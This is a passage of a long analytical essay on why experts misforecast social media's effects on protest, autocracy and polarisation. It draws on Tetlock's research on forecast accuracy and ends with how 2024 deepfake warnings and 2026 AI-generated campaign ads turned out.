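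The good effects in autocracies are on what citizens know and do. The review did not cover how politicians and institutions behave, so its findings are compatible with the spread of autocracy since 2010, because people can learn and protest more while their government becomes harder to remove.

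## Why the forecasters erred

Critics and some of the forecasters have blamed the errors of 2009 to 2013 on half a dozen habits of mind. These explanations are easy to make in hindsight, and they are more convincing when the habit appears in something people wrote or said before they knew the outcome.

### Hope and expectation

Desirability bias is the tendency to judge an outcome more likely because one wants it. The obvious evidence for it is in the 2012 report on technology firms, where Pew Research Center noted that many who chose the hopeful scenario called it more a hope than a prediction, and some expected the opposite.

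But people who voted for what they hoped while expecting the reverse were not biased in this sense, because they knew the difference and told the researchers. Their answers inflated the hopeful vote but do not show that anyone's judgement was faulty. Jonathan Grudin, a researcher at Microsoft, is a better example of the bias. He wrote in the same survey that he remained "fairly optimistic" because firms that controlled content for governments would risk customers abandoning them "in droves". He cited no case of this in his printed answer, and Apple's customers did not leave over its concessions to China.

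Some forecasters were optimistic on purpose. "The Long Boom", a 1997 *Wired* article by the futurists Peter Leyden and Peter Schwartz, predicted 25 years of prosperity and freedom. They wanted to spread a "radically optimistic meme" because they thought a hopeful picture would help people through hard times. In *The Curse of the Long Boom*, David Karpf, who studies media and politics at George Washington University, argues that they started from the conclusion and then found trends to fit it. He also sees a commercial motive, and said in a conversation published by the Social Science Research Council that much of this kind of writing is about "promoting the next IPO".

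Hope explains only some of the errors. Most of the experts rejected the attractive forecast that the internet would make people more tolerant, and Pariser did not want the filter bubble he predicted.

### One revolution as the model

Forecasters who reason from one striking case neglect the reference class, the set of past cases from which to judge a new one. On 10 February 2011, the day before Hosni Mubarak resigned, Weintraub (2011) quoted the advice of Google executive Wael Ghonim: "If you want to free a society give them Internet access". The next month Fortune (2011) published a journalist's generalisation from Ghonim's story, that social networks let citizens organise "without the fear of government retribution". But state security had held Ghonim blindfolded in a cell for eleven days, and the same article reported him thanking Google for helping to get him released.

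Still, a single case can refute a claim that something cannot happen, and Egypt did count against the view that online networks produce only safe gestures. Sarah Jackson, a communication scholar who took part in the conversation with Karpf, thinks the uprisings undermined Gladwell's pessimism almost at once. She thinks Western optimists then wrongly credited the internet with what decades of dangerous organising on the ground had achieved.

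A proper reference class would not have made the optimists much more cautious about predicting that rulers would fall, either. Chenoweth's figures show that nonviolent campaigns had succeeded fairly often for half a century. Someone who knew this in early 2011 had good reason to expect more victories, though the figures do not show whether democracy would follow and last.

### A medium that stood still

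Many forecasters assumed that the internet of 2020 would be a larger version of the one they were using. Christine Boese, who predicted in 2007–08 that it would polarise people, told Elon University in 2020 that the "social feed" and algorithmic personalisation had not yet been a powerful social force when she made her prediction. She had been very confident because she had written her 1998 doctoral dissertation on polarised online groups, and she was right about the direction. But she was surprised that the hostility spread so far into ordinary life, because she had thought it needed the social distance of online spaces.

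Jamais Cascio described a related mistake to Elon University. He said that in the 2000s one could plausibly see the internet as a medium for information, since popular tools such as blogs made facts easier to find. It turned out to be mainly a medium for dealing with other people, so he had "entirely missed" its effect on emotion. Chat programs had been popular since before the web, which he said should have been a clue.

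The change was foreseeable, since Pariser based a forecast on personalisation in 2011. But even he focused on the danger of what a feed would hide, whereas on X the posts it added seem to have mattered more.

Karpf argued in 2012 that the internet was changing too fast for researchers to assume other things would stay equal from one study to the next. Karpf (2019) retracted this in *Something I No Longer Believe* and asked whether the pace was slowing. If it was, the forecasters of 2010 had an unusually difficult job, because the internet was changing faster then.

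### The first people online

Early users of a technology are rarely typical of those who come later, but some forecasters generalized from them. Gibson, a scholar at Wheaton College who has traced the history of hopes for digital democracy, finds this error in Howard Rheingold's *The Virtual Community* (1993) and William Mitchell's *City of Bits* (1995). Both books compared the internet to the agora, the marketplace where citizens of ancient Athens did business and discussed public affairs. Rheingold had watched thoughtful written debates among the people then online, and in Gibson's view, he and the others assumed that everybody else would quickly become the same sort of citizen. The Pew and Elon panels had a similar perspective because so many of their members were early users.

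Cascio said many forecasters assumed it was good in itself that the internet let marginalised groups find one another. They forgot, he said, that some groups are marginal "because they are actively harmful".

Gibson warns against calling the early writers merely naive. They were comparing the internet with an America where a few companies controlled television, and Rheingold sensibly asked whether democracy was safer when a few people could broadcast or when every citizen could. But the early writers did not foresee that the internet would create media empires of its own.

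Others foresaw the trouble, including some of the experts who doubted that the internet would spread tolerance. Jackson recalls that feminists, especially women of colour, were describing trolling and fake accounts on Twitter years before the 2016 election made such things a national concern. The people with the most prominent platforms gave these warnings little attention, so the forecasters erred partly in whom they listened to.

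### Opponents who learn

In 2011 Jeffrey Alexander, a policy analyst at the research institute SRI International, told Pew and Elon that dissidents were "more technology-savvy than dictatorships". He expected them to use digital tools for their own purposes more effectively than governments could use them for surveillance.

This was a fair description of Egypt at the start of that year. Ghonim says that Mubarak's government did not even understand the campaign against it. But in *Remaking Social Media for the Next Revolution*, an MIT Technology Review interview with Zeynep Tufekci, he said that while Mubarak had largely ignored the internet, the military-led government that followed drowned out dissenting voices with propaganda and terrorised people who spoke up online. Alexander had treated a temporary lead as permanent. Karpf says the biggest reason people get the future wrong is that they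 do not ask how those who already hold power will respond.

This error is harder to excuse than the others. MacKinnon had described China's methods in 2010, and Morozov's book was out by the time Alexander answered. His best defense is that protesters learn too, so knowing that both sides will adapt does not tell a forecaster which will be ahead in a given year. Egypt's army also removed an elected president by force in 2013, and it could have done so without knowing how to use Facebook well.

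### Claims that no event can refute

Some forecasts were too vague to be proved wrong. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. Forecasters whose predictions seem to have failed also commonly defend them by saying that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually.

Some forecasts in the 2012 report were vague. One anonymous respondent thought that both trends would continue "in a kind of yin and yang struggle". Hugh Cline, who taught at Columbia University, expected firms to pursue many different policies with varied results. In 2020, Stephen Downes came close to the defence that a forecast was wrong only about timing when he allowed another ten years for responsive institutions.

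Karpf thinks futurists' scenarios work in much the same way, since an author can present a prediction as only one possible future and disown it later. "The Long Boom" had a sidebar listing ten things that might spoil its scenario, including "an uncontrollable plague" and a Russia run by kleptocrats, but the 11,000-word article barely discussed them.

A hedged forecast can still be specific enough to be proved wrong. danah boyd's forecast that companies would work with some governments and refuse others sounds as noncommittal as Cline's answer, but uniform resistance or uniform compliance would have disproved it, while Cline's answer excluded almost nothing. Vagueness explains why so few forecasters had to notice their errors, but not really why they made them.

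### Changing one's mind in public

In his TED talk *Let's design social media that drives real change*, given nearly five years after the uprising, Ghonim recalled his old claim and said "I was wrong". After Mubarak fell, he explained, supporters of the army and of the Islamists turned on each other, and social media spread rumours and hate speech between them. He stopped posting on the day of the 2013 coup and stayed silent for more than two years. He also complained that social media push people to post sharp opinions about complicated events. Because the posts stay online forever, he said, people become less willing to revise those opinions, a problem that applies directly to forecasting. He suggested that a platform could count how many people had changed their minds and reward it.

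Evan Williams, a co-founder of Twitter, told the *New York Times* in 2017 that he had expected the world to become better automatically once everybody could speak freely. "I was wrong about that," he said (Calfas, 2017). Two months earlier, Donald Trump had said that he might not have become president without Twitter. Williams went further in 2023, seven months into Elon Musk's ownership of the company, when he said the idea of social media was "probably the thing I'm questioning the most" (Fortune, 2023).

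Admissions like these are rare and creditable, but the new views rest on the same kind of evidence as the original claims and are no better supported. Ghonim generalised from Egypt both times. Williams recanted after an election in which Fujiwara and colleagues estimated that Twitter had reduced Trump's vote.

Others believed in hindsight that they had been right. Nicholas Carr, whose 2008 essay "Is Google Making Us Stupid?" prompted one of the Pew and Elon questions, told Elon in 2020 that he wished research had proved him wrong, but that it gave his argument "broad new support". In some experiments supporting his view, the mere presence of a phone reduced people's working memory. Elon cited a 2019 research review that partly supported Carr and partly supported his main critic, Cascio. Carr's claim to have been right is therefore at least arguable.

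Leyden's assessment of "The Long Boom" is much harder to defend. A quarter of a century after the article appeared, he wrote that its broad lines had "pretty much played out by 2020". He conceded that all ten of its "spoilers", the events it said could derail the boom, had happened in some form, but found it remarkable that they had not stopped the story. If a pandemic and a kleptocratic Russia do not count against a forecast of worldwide prosperity and freedom, it is hard to imagine what would. Karpf comments that people who refit their predictions in this way never learn anything from them. Leyden listed as successes the growth in internet users from 25 million to 4 billion, China's economic rise and the stock market. But the article had also predicted a new "spirit of generosity" in American life and a Russian economy on solid foundations by about 2005.

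### Were these experts worse than others?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of expert forecasts and reported it in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over almost twenty years, he collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 people whose work involved political or economic forecasting. For each question, an expert spread ten points over three possible outcomes, for example that a government would lose ground, hold its position or strengthen it. Tetlock then scored the forecasts on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is high if events that an expert calls 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. Discrimination is high if the expert gives clearly different probabilities to events that happen and events that don't.

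The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same, as Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner recount in Cato Unbound's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011). How experts thought mattered more than their qualifications or politics. Those who applied one big idea to everything ("hedgehogs") did worse than random guessing, while those who combined many sources and often said "maybe" ("foxes") did modestly better.

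Tetlock's test may have understated the experts' skill. Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* reports the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that hard questions with only a few permitted answers make random guessing look better than it is, because the guesser can't predict something absurd. Tetlock and colleagues note that the study promised its experts anonymity and had no public winners, so the experts had little reason to try hard.

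A newer test is closer to the subject of social media because it concerned gradual social change. The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, asked teams of social scientists to predict twelve American trends month by month, including political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias. In May 2020, 86 teams, given more than three years of past data, forecast the next twelve months. In a second round that November, 120 teams forecast the next six months.

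The organisers measured error with a ratio:

score = average size of the forecast errors ÷ average month-to-month change in the past data.

A team's score is its average miss divided by the figure's usual monthly change in the earlier data, so a team that missed by 3 points on average on a figure that usually moved by 2 points a month scored 1.5. A score of 1 means the forecasts missed by as much as someone would have in the earlier data by always expecting next month to equal this month. The teams' average score was above 1 on nine of the twelve trends in the first round and on eight in the second.

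That yardstick is harsh, since the past data came mostly from before the pandemic. The organisers therefore also compared the teams with three simple methods applied to the same period: the historical average, a random walk (which starts from the latest figure and changes at random) and a straight line through past figures. The teams beat all three on only one trend in the first round and on five in the second. In the first round, they were no more accurate overall than 802 members of the public who had seen the same data. On polarisation the teams did fairly well at first, but in the second round their errors were about twice as large as those of the straight line.

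Teams' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. About half the teams relied on theory or intuition instead of a statistical model of the data, and they did worse than the rest. Simple models did better than complicated ones. Teams did slightly better if they had published research on the topic or had previously entered a forecasting competition.

Against this background, the forecasters of social media look ordinary. The Pew and Elon panels did a little worse than a coin toss and Tetlock's experts a little better than chance, but five survey questions are too few to establish a difference. Other forecasters missed the Arab Spring too. Gardner and Tetlock found no hint of it in *The Economist*'s volume of forecasts for 2011, and knew of nobody who had predicted it. American intelligence analysts had often reported that forces capable of causing unrest existed in Tunisia and Egypt, but those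 forces had existed for decades, so their presence didn't indicate which year unrest would break out.

Better forecasting is possible in some conditions. From 2011 an American intelligence research agency ran a tournament on more than 200 questions, and Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team. Its best method of combining forecasts gave the correct outcome a better than even chance 86.2 per cent of the time. Training people to avoid common biases improved accuracy by about 10 per cent, as did having them work in teams or prediction markets. But the questions generally concerned events less than a year away, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, and each had a precise answer. Almost no questions in the debate about social media were both short-term and precise.

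### Learning, or a change of mood?

By the end of the 2010s expert opinion had become more pessimistic. In the summer of 2019 Pew Research Center and Elon University asked 979 technologists, researchers, business leaders and activists how people's use of technology would affect "core aspects of democracy and democratic representation" by 2030. *Many Tech Experts Say Digital Disruption Will Hurt Democracy* (2020) reports that 49 per cent expected it mostly to weaken them, 33 per cent expected it mostly to strengthen them, and 18 per cent expected no significant change. Ten years earlier a large majority had expected online cooperation to make institutions more responsive.

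The shift is smaller than it looks, because the earlier question covered more than government, allowed no neutral answer, and was answered by a different group of people. Some people who answered both times had not changed their views. Downes still believed that the internet was gradually replacing representative democracy with something more participatory, and boyd still thought technology magnified good and bad alike. But Grudin, who had called himself fairly optimistic eight years earlier, now found it "difficult even to envision a positive outcome".

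Karpf sees two reasons why optimism faded. He says talk about technology always reflects the politics of the day, so he expects optimism to return when politics improves. He also says that optimists in the 1990s could dismiss problems because the internet "used to mostly exist in the future", but by 2016 people had its history to learn from.

The case that forecasters had learned is fairly good. Freedom House had recorded about three consecutive years of worldwide decline in freedom when the 2009–10 survey took place, and thirteen by 2019. Someone who simply expected the trend to continue would have become pessimistic, and extrapolating in this way did slightly better than Tetlock's average expert. The reasons people gave had improved too. The report's first theme is that those with power will build systems to serve themselves, a response that Alexander and others had left out in 2011.

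Other reasons look more like overcorrection. Respondents feared that "reality distortion" by technology was crushing trust in democratic institutions, at a time when most Americans were seeing very little false news. The experts had changed their minds about the direction of the effect but were no more modest about its size. Eighty-two per cent expected technology to change democracy noticeably for better or worse, yet most of the experiments on feeds have since found small effects or none. Jackson agrees with a remark in the same conversation that pessimistic accounts of technology neglect social context and human choice as much as the optimistic ones did.

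Gibson's history is also evidence that experience doesn't steadily correct forecasts. Hopes of democratic renewal returned with blogs, then the "participatory web", then social media, each time after the previous technology had disappointed. In 2011 Jared Cohen, who had just left the State Department, called Facebook "one of the most organic tools for democracy promotion" ever seen. If democracy is weaker in 2030, the pessimists may still be wrong about technology's part in it.

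### How naive were they?

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and Tetlock found it among the experts he studied. It affects judgements of the early forecasts, and it is easy to miss because it also affects what the forecasters say about themselves.

Ghonim and Cascio both sound more naive in their later accounts of themselves than they do in the record. In his talk, Ghonim quoted his younger self as saying that "all you need is the internet" to liberate a society, but the wording Weintraub printed in 2011 was less absolute. In May of that year, three months after Mubarak's fall, MIT News reported Ghonim telling an audience that "after a revolution, things are messy" and that Egypt was in a political vacuum. Cascio said in 2020 that many forecasters, including himself, had been "simply too optimistic",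 but in 2007–08 he had been among the doubters on the question of tolerance.

A fairer test of naivety is whether good contrary evidence was available at the time. By that test Alexander was naive, since he could have read in 2010 how China was managing online dissent. Boese was not, because nobody could have studied the effects of a type of feed that hardly existed. Ghonim falls in between. The government that had just detained him for eleven days had never tried to understand Facebook, and he had not yet seen a government that understood it.

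## How the verdict changes with the time horizon

In late December 2011 the magazine *Wired* ran an article by Bill Wasik headlined "Gladwell vs. Shirky: A Year Later, Scoring the Debate Over Social-Media Revolutions". By then the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt had lost power, rebels had killed Muammar Gaddafi, and Russians had just protested in large numbers against fraud in a parliamentary election. Two years later, with the army back in charge of Egypt and Syria at war, the same scoring would have come out quite differently.

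Others had reached a verdict even sooner. During the Egyptian protests, a writer at the trade publication MediaPost called Gladwell "self-evidently, embarrassingly wrong". Meanwhile, Jay Rosen, who teaches journalism at New York University, was collecting articles that said the opposite, including one that responded to Mubarak's resignation by insisting that Twitter had nothing to do with it. In PressThink's *The “Twitter Can’t Topple Dictators” Article*, Rosen complained that these articles refuted a claim hardly anyone had made.

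Farrell, who later reviewed Morozov's book, gave a more useful answer when Gladwell's essay first appeared. He and five colleagues had gone through the research for the US Institute of Peace, and he wrote in *Blogs, Bullets and Bullshit*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, that they had more or less "no idea" whether online media weakened authoritarian rule or polarised groups.

### Four claims scored at five dates

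The table scores four claims at each date, using only what a well-informed observer could have known then. The score for the claim that protests topple autocrats also depends on whether a freer government followed. Mubarak's resignation in 2011 remains a fact, but later rulers can undo what protesters gained from it.

| Date | Online tools raise protest turnout | Protests topple autocrats | Autocrats adapt | Feeds polarise democracies |
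|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2011 | Probably: Tunisia and Egypt, but no measurements | Yes: three Arab rulers gone, free elections in Tunisia | Unclear: China copes, but Egypt's shutdown failed | Unclear: Pariser's examples only |
| 2013 | Probably: Turkey and Brazil add cases | Doubtful: coup in Egypt, war in Syria | Probably: a large study shows how selectively China censors | Unclear: little new evidence |
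| 2016 | Yes, in Russia: a working paper on VK | Mostly no: Tunisia is the only democracy left of the six | Yes: China has tightened control of Weibo | Doubtful in research, widely believed after Trump's win |
| 2020 | Yes: strong studies of Russia and Africa | Doubtful: Sudan's ruler falls, but success rates are down | Yes: 213 shutdowns in a year, mass surveillance in Xinjiang | Perhaps slightly: one experiment on leaving Facebook |
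| 2026 | Yes, moderately: China too, until controls tightened | Sometimes, but democracy rarely lasts | Mostly yes: Iran's rulers survive, Bangladesh's does not | Not detectably over months; longer periods untested |

These grades are judgement calls, and another scorer could move several of them by a step, but the verdict on toppling autocrats would still have reversed within two years. Suppose someone in 2010 had given Egypt an 80 per cent chance of having a freely elected president at the end of a given year. For 2012, when Mohamed Morsi was in office, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.04 (lower is better). For 2013, after the army had removed him, it gets 0.64.

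The verdict on turnout hardly changed, but the evidence for it did. In 2011 it rested on a few famous cases, which are weak support for a causal claim, so the observer who said "probably" was right on little evidence. The effect of feeds was disputed in late 2016. Many commentators blamed them for Donald Trump's victory, but the only large measurement, by Facebook's own researchers, had found that ranking removed little opposing news.

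### Spreading, adapting, measuring

Some of these changes happened in the world, and some happened only in what researchers knew about it. Three separate delays were at work.

Technologies take time to spread, and when the early forecasts were made, most of the people they concerned did not yet carry a phone that could show a feed. Effects may also appear only above a minimum number of users, as VK's did. Anyone who had studied only the Russian cities below that number would have wrongly concluded that the network was irrelevant.

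People and governments then adapt. A toy model shows what this can do to a verdict. Let

gain(*t*) = *b* × *s*(*t*) − *c* × *s*(*t* − *d*),

where *s* is the percentage of people on the network in year *t*, *b* is what protesters gain from each percentage point, *c* is what the government wins back, and *d* is how many years behind the government runs. Say that 10 per cent of the population joins each year for six years, after which growth stops at 60 per cent, with *b* = 1, *c* = 1.2 and *d* = 3. In year 3 the protesters' gain is 30, because the government has not begun to respond. In year 6 it is 60 − 36 = 24. In year 9 it is 60 − 72 = −12, and the network now helps the government. An audit in year 3 and an audit in year 9 would both be accurate and would disagree about the sign.

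The numbers are invented, and *c* need not exceed *b*. If *c* were 0.5, protesters would end up with half of what they would have gained if the government had never responded. That is roughly what happened on Weibo after China tightened its controls.

Research delays the verdict further. Enikolopov and colleagues had a working paper by 2015 on VK's part in Russia's December 2011 protests. FREE Policy Briefs' *Does Social Media Promote Protests?* (2015) used it that November to predict that social media would also encourage volunteering and crowdfunding. The final study appeared in *Econometrica* in July 2020, more than eight and a half years after the protests. A correction, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova's *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”* (2023), followed nearly three years later.

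In the meantime, VK's founder, Pavel Durov, lost his post and left Russia in 2014, and a company controlled by Alisher Usmanov, a billionaire on good terms with the Kremlin, took full ownership. By the time the best evidence about VK appeared, activists had much less reason to trust the platform. The Weibo study took even longer, appearing in 2024 with main results that cover the years up to 2013. Experiments are faster, but the Meta studies of the 2020 election and the X study of 2023 each took about three years to publish.

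### Amara's law

Technologists call this pattern Amara's law, which says that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara, who ran the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates the saying to 1978 and cites a 1965 line in which the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider already called much the same thought a "modern maxim". Matt Ridley could not establish when or where Amara said it, and wrote in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* that colleagues placed it in the 1960s or 1970s.

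The economist Shane Greenstein offers an explanation for both halves of the law in Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026). Early on, forecasters look at what the product can do and overlook the dull obstacles to using it, such as purchasing rules, training, old equipment and staff who like their routines. Later, thousands of firms and users remove the obstacles by trial and error, and their separate changes combine into something nobody designed. Napster, the file-sharing service, showed around 2000 that people wanted music online, but the industry had no licences or payment systems for it. Two decades later, streaming had reorganised the whole business. Greenstein traces both errors to the habit of focusing on the technology and neglecting the economy around it. Curran made a similar point about the internet forecasts of the 1990s.

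Parts of the record fit well with the idea that people overestimate a technology's short-term effects and underestimate its long-term ones. Commentators expected too much of Twitter in Iran in 2009. Online shopping took off only after Curran had called it a disappointment. The loss of confidence in government that followed the arrival of 3G took a decade to build up, and few people had considered such an effect in 2010.

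Other cases do not fit the law. Shirky expected slow change, but two presidents fell within weeks of his essay, so he underestimated the short-run effect if the networks contributed at all. Weibo's effect on protest was larger in its first years than later. Egypt and Tunisia fit worst, because the law concerns the size of an effect and does not cover an apparent gain that turns into a loss.

There is also some statistical evidence against using Amara's law to correct dates. If forecasters were usually too impatient, most predicted events should have happened later than forecast. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) found that predictions were as likely to put an event too late as too early. But they studied forecasts of when technologies would arrive, while Amara's law is about the technologies' effects, so both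 could be right.

A more awkward problem is that nobody has defined how long the short run lasts, so the saying can't be proved wrong at any date.

### Accuracy over ten years and more

Few people have checked forecasts over such long periods. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found serious limitations in all the existing studies, partly because old forecasts are often too loosely worded to score. Some are clear enough, such as a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure was about 6.15 billion, so the forecast was about 3 per cent too high. This was unusually easy to predict because most of the people who would be alive in 2000 had already been born.

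Inventions are harder to forecast. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that a panel judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely. Those about computing and communication were the well-known exception. Forecasts of military technology have also been accurate. Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, put their accuracy at 76 per cent or better, depending on what counts as accurate.

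Almost no one had studied political forecasts over such periods until Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, returned to questions that Tetlock had put to 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The forecasters had estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether particular borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. The last forecasts came due in 2022.

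| Horizon | Nuclear weapons: forecasters | Nuclear weapons: benchmark | Borders: forecasters | Borders: benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 years | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 years | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

These are average Brier scores, so lower is better. The benchmark gives every country the same probability, the share of cases in which the event happened. It is hard to beat because nobody could have known that share in advance.

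The forecasters scored much better than the Pew and Elon panels, which averaged 0.32, but mostly because their questions were easier. Few countries acquire nuclear weapons, so a forecaster who gave every country a zero chance would have scored 0.12 over 25 years. The comparison with the benchmark is more informative. On borders, the forecasters' error was about a third smaller than the benchmark's at five years but only about an eighth smaller at 25. Specialists in nuclear proliferation did better than the others on nuclear weapons (0.05 against 0.08 at 25 years), while specialists in border disputes had no advantage on borders.

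Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. The samples were small, forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and the researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. They also point out how much scores depend on luck. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the risk of nuclear war within ten years at 5 per cent on average, and the other forecasters at 13 per cent. No nuclear war occurred, so the specialists scored better, but a single one would have reversed the ranking. The same people gave probabilities for 50 and 100 years ahead, and nobody can finish scoring those until 2097.

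A longer horizon also makes an event more likely to happen at some point. If the risk is a constant *f* each year, the chance that the event happens at least once in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*.

If Iran's rulers had a 2 per cent chance of falling each year, their chance of falling would be 18 per cent over ten years and 64 per cent over fifty. Diamond's claim that the internet would "eventually" bring them down therefore becomes more likely to be right about the outcome as the period lengthens, even if the internet contributes nothing. Tetlock's forecasters tended to underrate how much risk adds up over time. Most of those who saw a risk of 10 per cent or more over five years raised their estimates too little for the longer periods.

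A forecast can be less accurate over a longer period and still have a larger advantage over assuming no change. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) tested a theory that a moral opinion spreads if people can defend it with arguments nearly everyone accepts, such as harm or fairness, and loses ground if they can't. The researchers used the theory to "predict" American opinion in 2018 on 63 issues from data ending in earlier years. With data ending in 2016, assuming no change gave a typical error of about 2.9 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the theory. With data ending in 2010, the errors were 6.7 and 4.5 points. The theory's advantage grew because a steady influence on opinion has more time to show through the noise. The test somewhat overstates the theory's accuracy because the results were already known and the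 researchers had measured the arguments after much of the change had taken place.

A ten-year forecast is therefore reasonable only if something keeps pushing events in the same direction. Freedom House's scores have moved somewhat steadily in one direction since 2006, but the effect of a particular website on politics has not.

### Findings that go out of date

Kevin Munger, the political scientist who criticised the design of the Meta studies, thinks the problem affects research findings as well as forecasts. Social scientists usually worry about whether a result from one place holds in another. In *Knowledge Decays* (2019), Munger argues that research on online behaviour often lacks "temporal validity", meaning that its results don't hold at a later time.

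The Arab Spring is one example. Before the mid-2000s, a government that censored the press could expect favourable coverage. That stopped being true once enough people had phones with cameras and an internet connection. A researcher with a hundred excellent studies of censorship from before then could not have predicted the change from their data, because none of the studies included anyone with a smartphone. Statisticians can adjust for a different mix of young and old people, but not for something that did not exist when they collected the data. Munger recalls Bertrand Russell's chicken, which learns from daily experience to expect food from the farmer, until the day the farmer kills it.

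Social science findings have always described conditions from before they were published. This has mostly been harmless, because voters and parliaments change slowly compared with the time it takes to publish, but online services change faster. Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, calls the 2020 partnership with Meta the most ambitious research on social media so far. But its experiments tested an older kind of feed. By the time the first results appeared in July 2023, Facebook had been filling its main feed for a year with recommended posts from accounts that users did not follow.

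Munger proposes modest remedies. He wants researchers to spend more effort on plain description, such as regular surveys of who uses which services, because these are cheap to repeat and the data can't be collected later. He also thinks they need theory, since only theory gives them a basis for guessing what an unfamiliar service might do. Running experiments continuously would be better, but only the companies can afford it. Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024), in *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, question some of Munger's premises and argue that substantive knowledge of how a process works can justify applying a finding in new settings.

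The evidence on social media partly supports each side. Quite different services have helped people coordinate, from VK in 2011 to Weibo before the crackdown, and Nepalis used Discord in much the same way in 2025. Social media's political influence has been much less consistent. Twitter hurt Trump under its old owners, but its ranked feed favoured the right under the new one.

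## What this record says about forecasts of AI's effects on society

Some forecasts of AI's political effects can already be checked. The best known concern the 2024 elections. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, voices or video on request, had only recently become available to anyone with an internet connection. Many experts expected large numbers of deepfakes, fabricated recordings in which real people seem to say or do things they never did.

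### The deepfake warnings of 2024

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum (2024) ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe risk the world faced over the next two years, and tied the change in ranking to generative AI. Almost three billion people were due to vote, and the Forum expected "one of the biggest ever challenges to the democratic process". The ranking came from 1,490 experts, according to the Canadian research institute IISD. They rated how severe each risk was, whereas the Forum's 2013 survey had included a question about how likely each danger was. The 2024 ranking contains no probabilities, so it can't be given a Brier score.

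Some named experts described AI's dangers in alarming terms but said only what it could do, a claim that can be true even if the harm never happens. Carolina Klint of Marsh McLennan, the consultancy that co-produced the ranking, said that AI "can build out models for influencing large populations of voters", as CNBC Africa reported. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, called deepfakes of politicians an "atomic bomb" that could change how people vote, according to Jordi Calvet-Bademunt of the think tank The Future of Free Speech. In a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, 86 per cent of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information. As with the Pew and Elon panels, that figure is the share of people who were concerned, not the probability of harm.

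Some fakes did appear. Before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, up to 20,000 voters received calls in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them to save their votes for November. Biden won the primary easily. Donald Trump posted an AI-generated image of the singer Taylor Swift endorsing him, which Swift publicly corrected. Calvet-Bademunt reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results in Britain, France and other places it examined.

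*Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy* reports a similar view from the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, both at Harvard. They argued that the feared "death of truth" had not materialised, and that AI had mattered more as a tool of mass communication.

The warnings were therefore right that campaigns and tricksters would use deepfakes, but they overestimated the effect. They were also wrong about the timing, at least for the Forum's two-year period, which ended in January 2026. The closest event to the feared disruption was Romania's annulled presidential vote, where the evidence concerned a coordinated TikTok campaign and undeclared money. The quality of a fake matters little to people who want to believe a story, and a mislabelled photograph or a plain lie already convinced them. Forecasters overlooked this when they assumed that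 better fakes would deceive more people.

In defense of the warnings, finding no significant evidence of an effect does not rule out a shift of a few thousand votes, which can decide a close election. The same was true of the Russian tweets of 2016. The warnings may also have helped to prevent the predicted harm. PolitiFact recounts that sixteen American states passed laws on AI in elections, and The American Prospect (2026) reports that campaign staff held back because they feared a public backlash. This probably explains only a small part of the calm in 2024, because states without such laws had no deepfake disaster either. But it is a reason to agree with *Countdown to the Midterms* (Linzer and Harper, 2025) that the calm "should not be mistaken for stability".

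### What changed in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns stopped holding back on AI within two years. By May 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks American political advertising, had found 33 advertisements made or enhanced with AI. *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) reports 164 by early September, with just under $80 million spent on them. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports 220 advertisements and at least $137 million in spending by mid-October.

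After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put that total at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which implies campaigns spent about $60,000 on such advertisements in 2024. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 per cent of the advertisements.

These counts are too low, because the Wesleyan researchers relied on news reports, disclaimers and their own monitoring. More than 70 per cent of the videos they found carried no disclosure (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). Better searching may also explain some of the growth during the year. The $187 million is a small part of American campaign spending, which passed $15 billion in the 2024 cycle.

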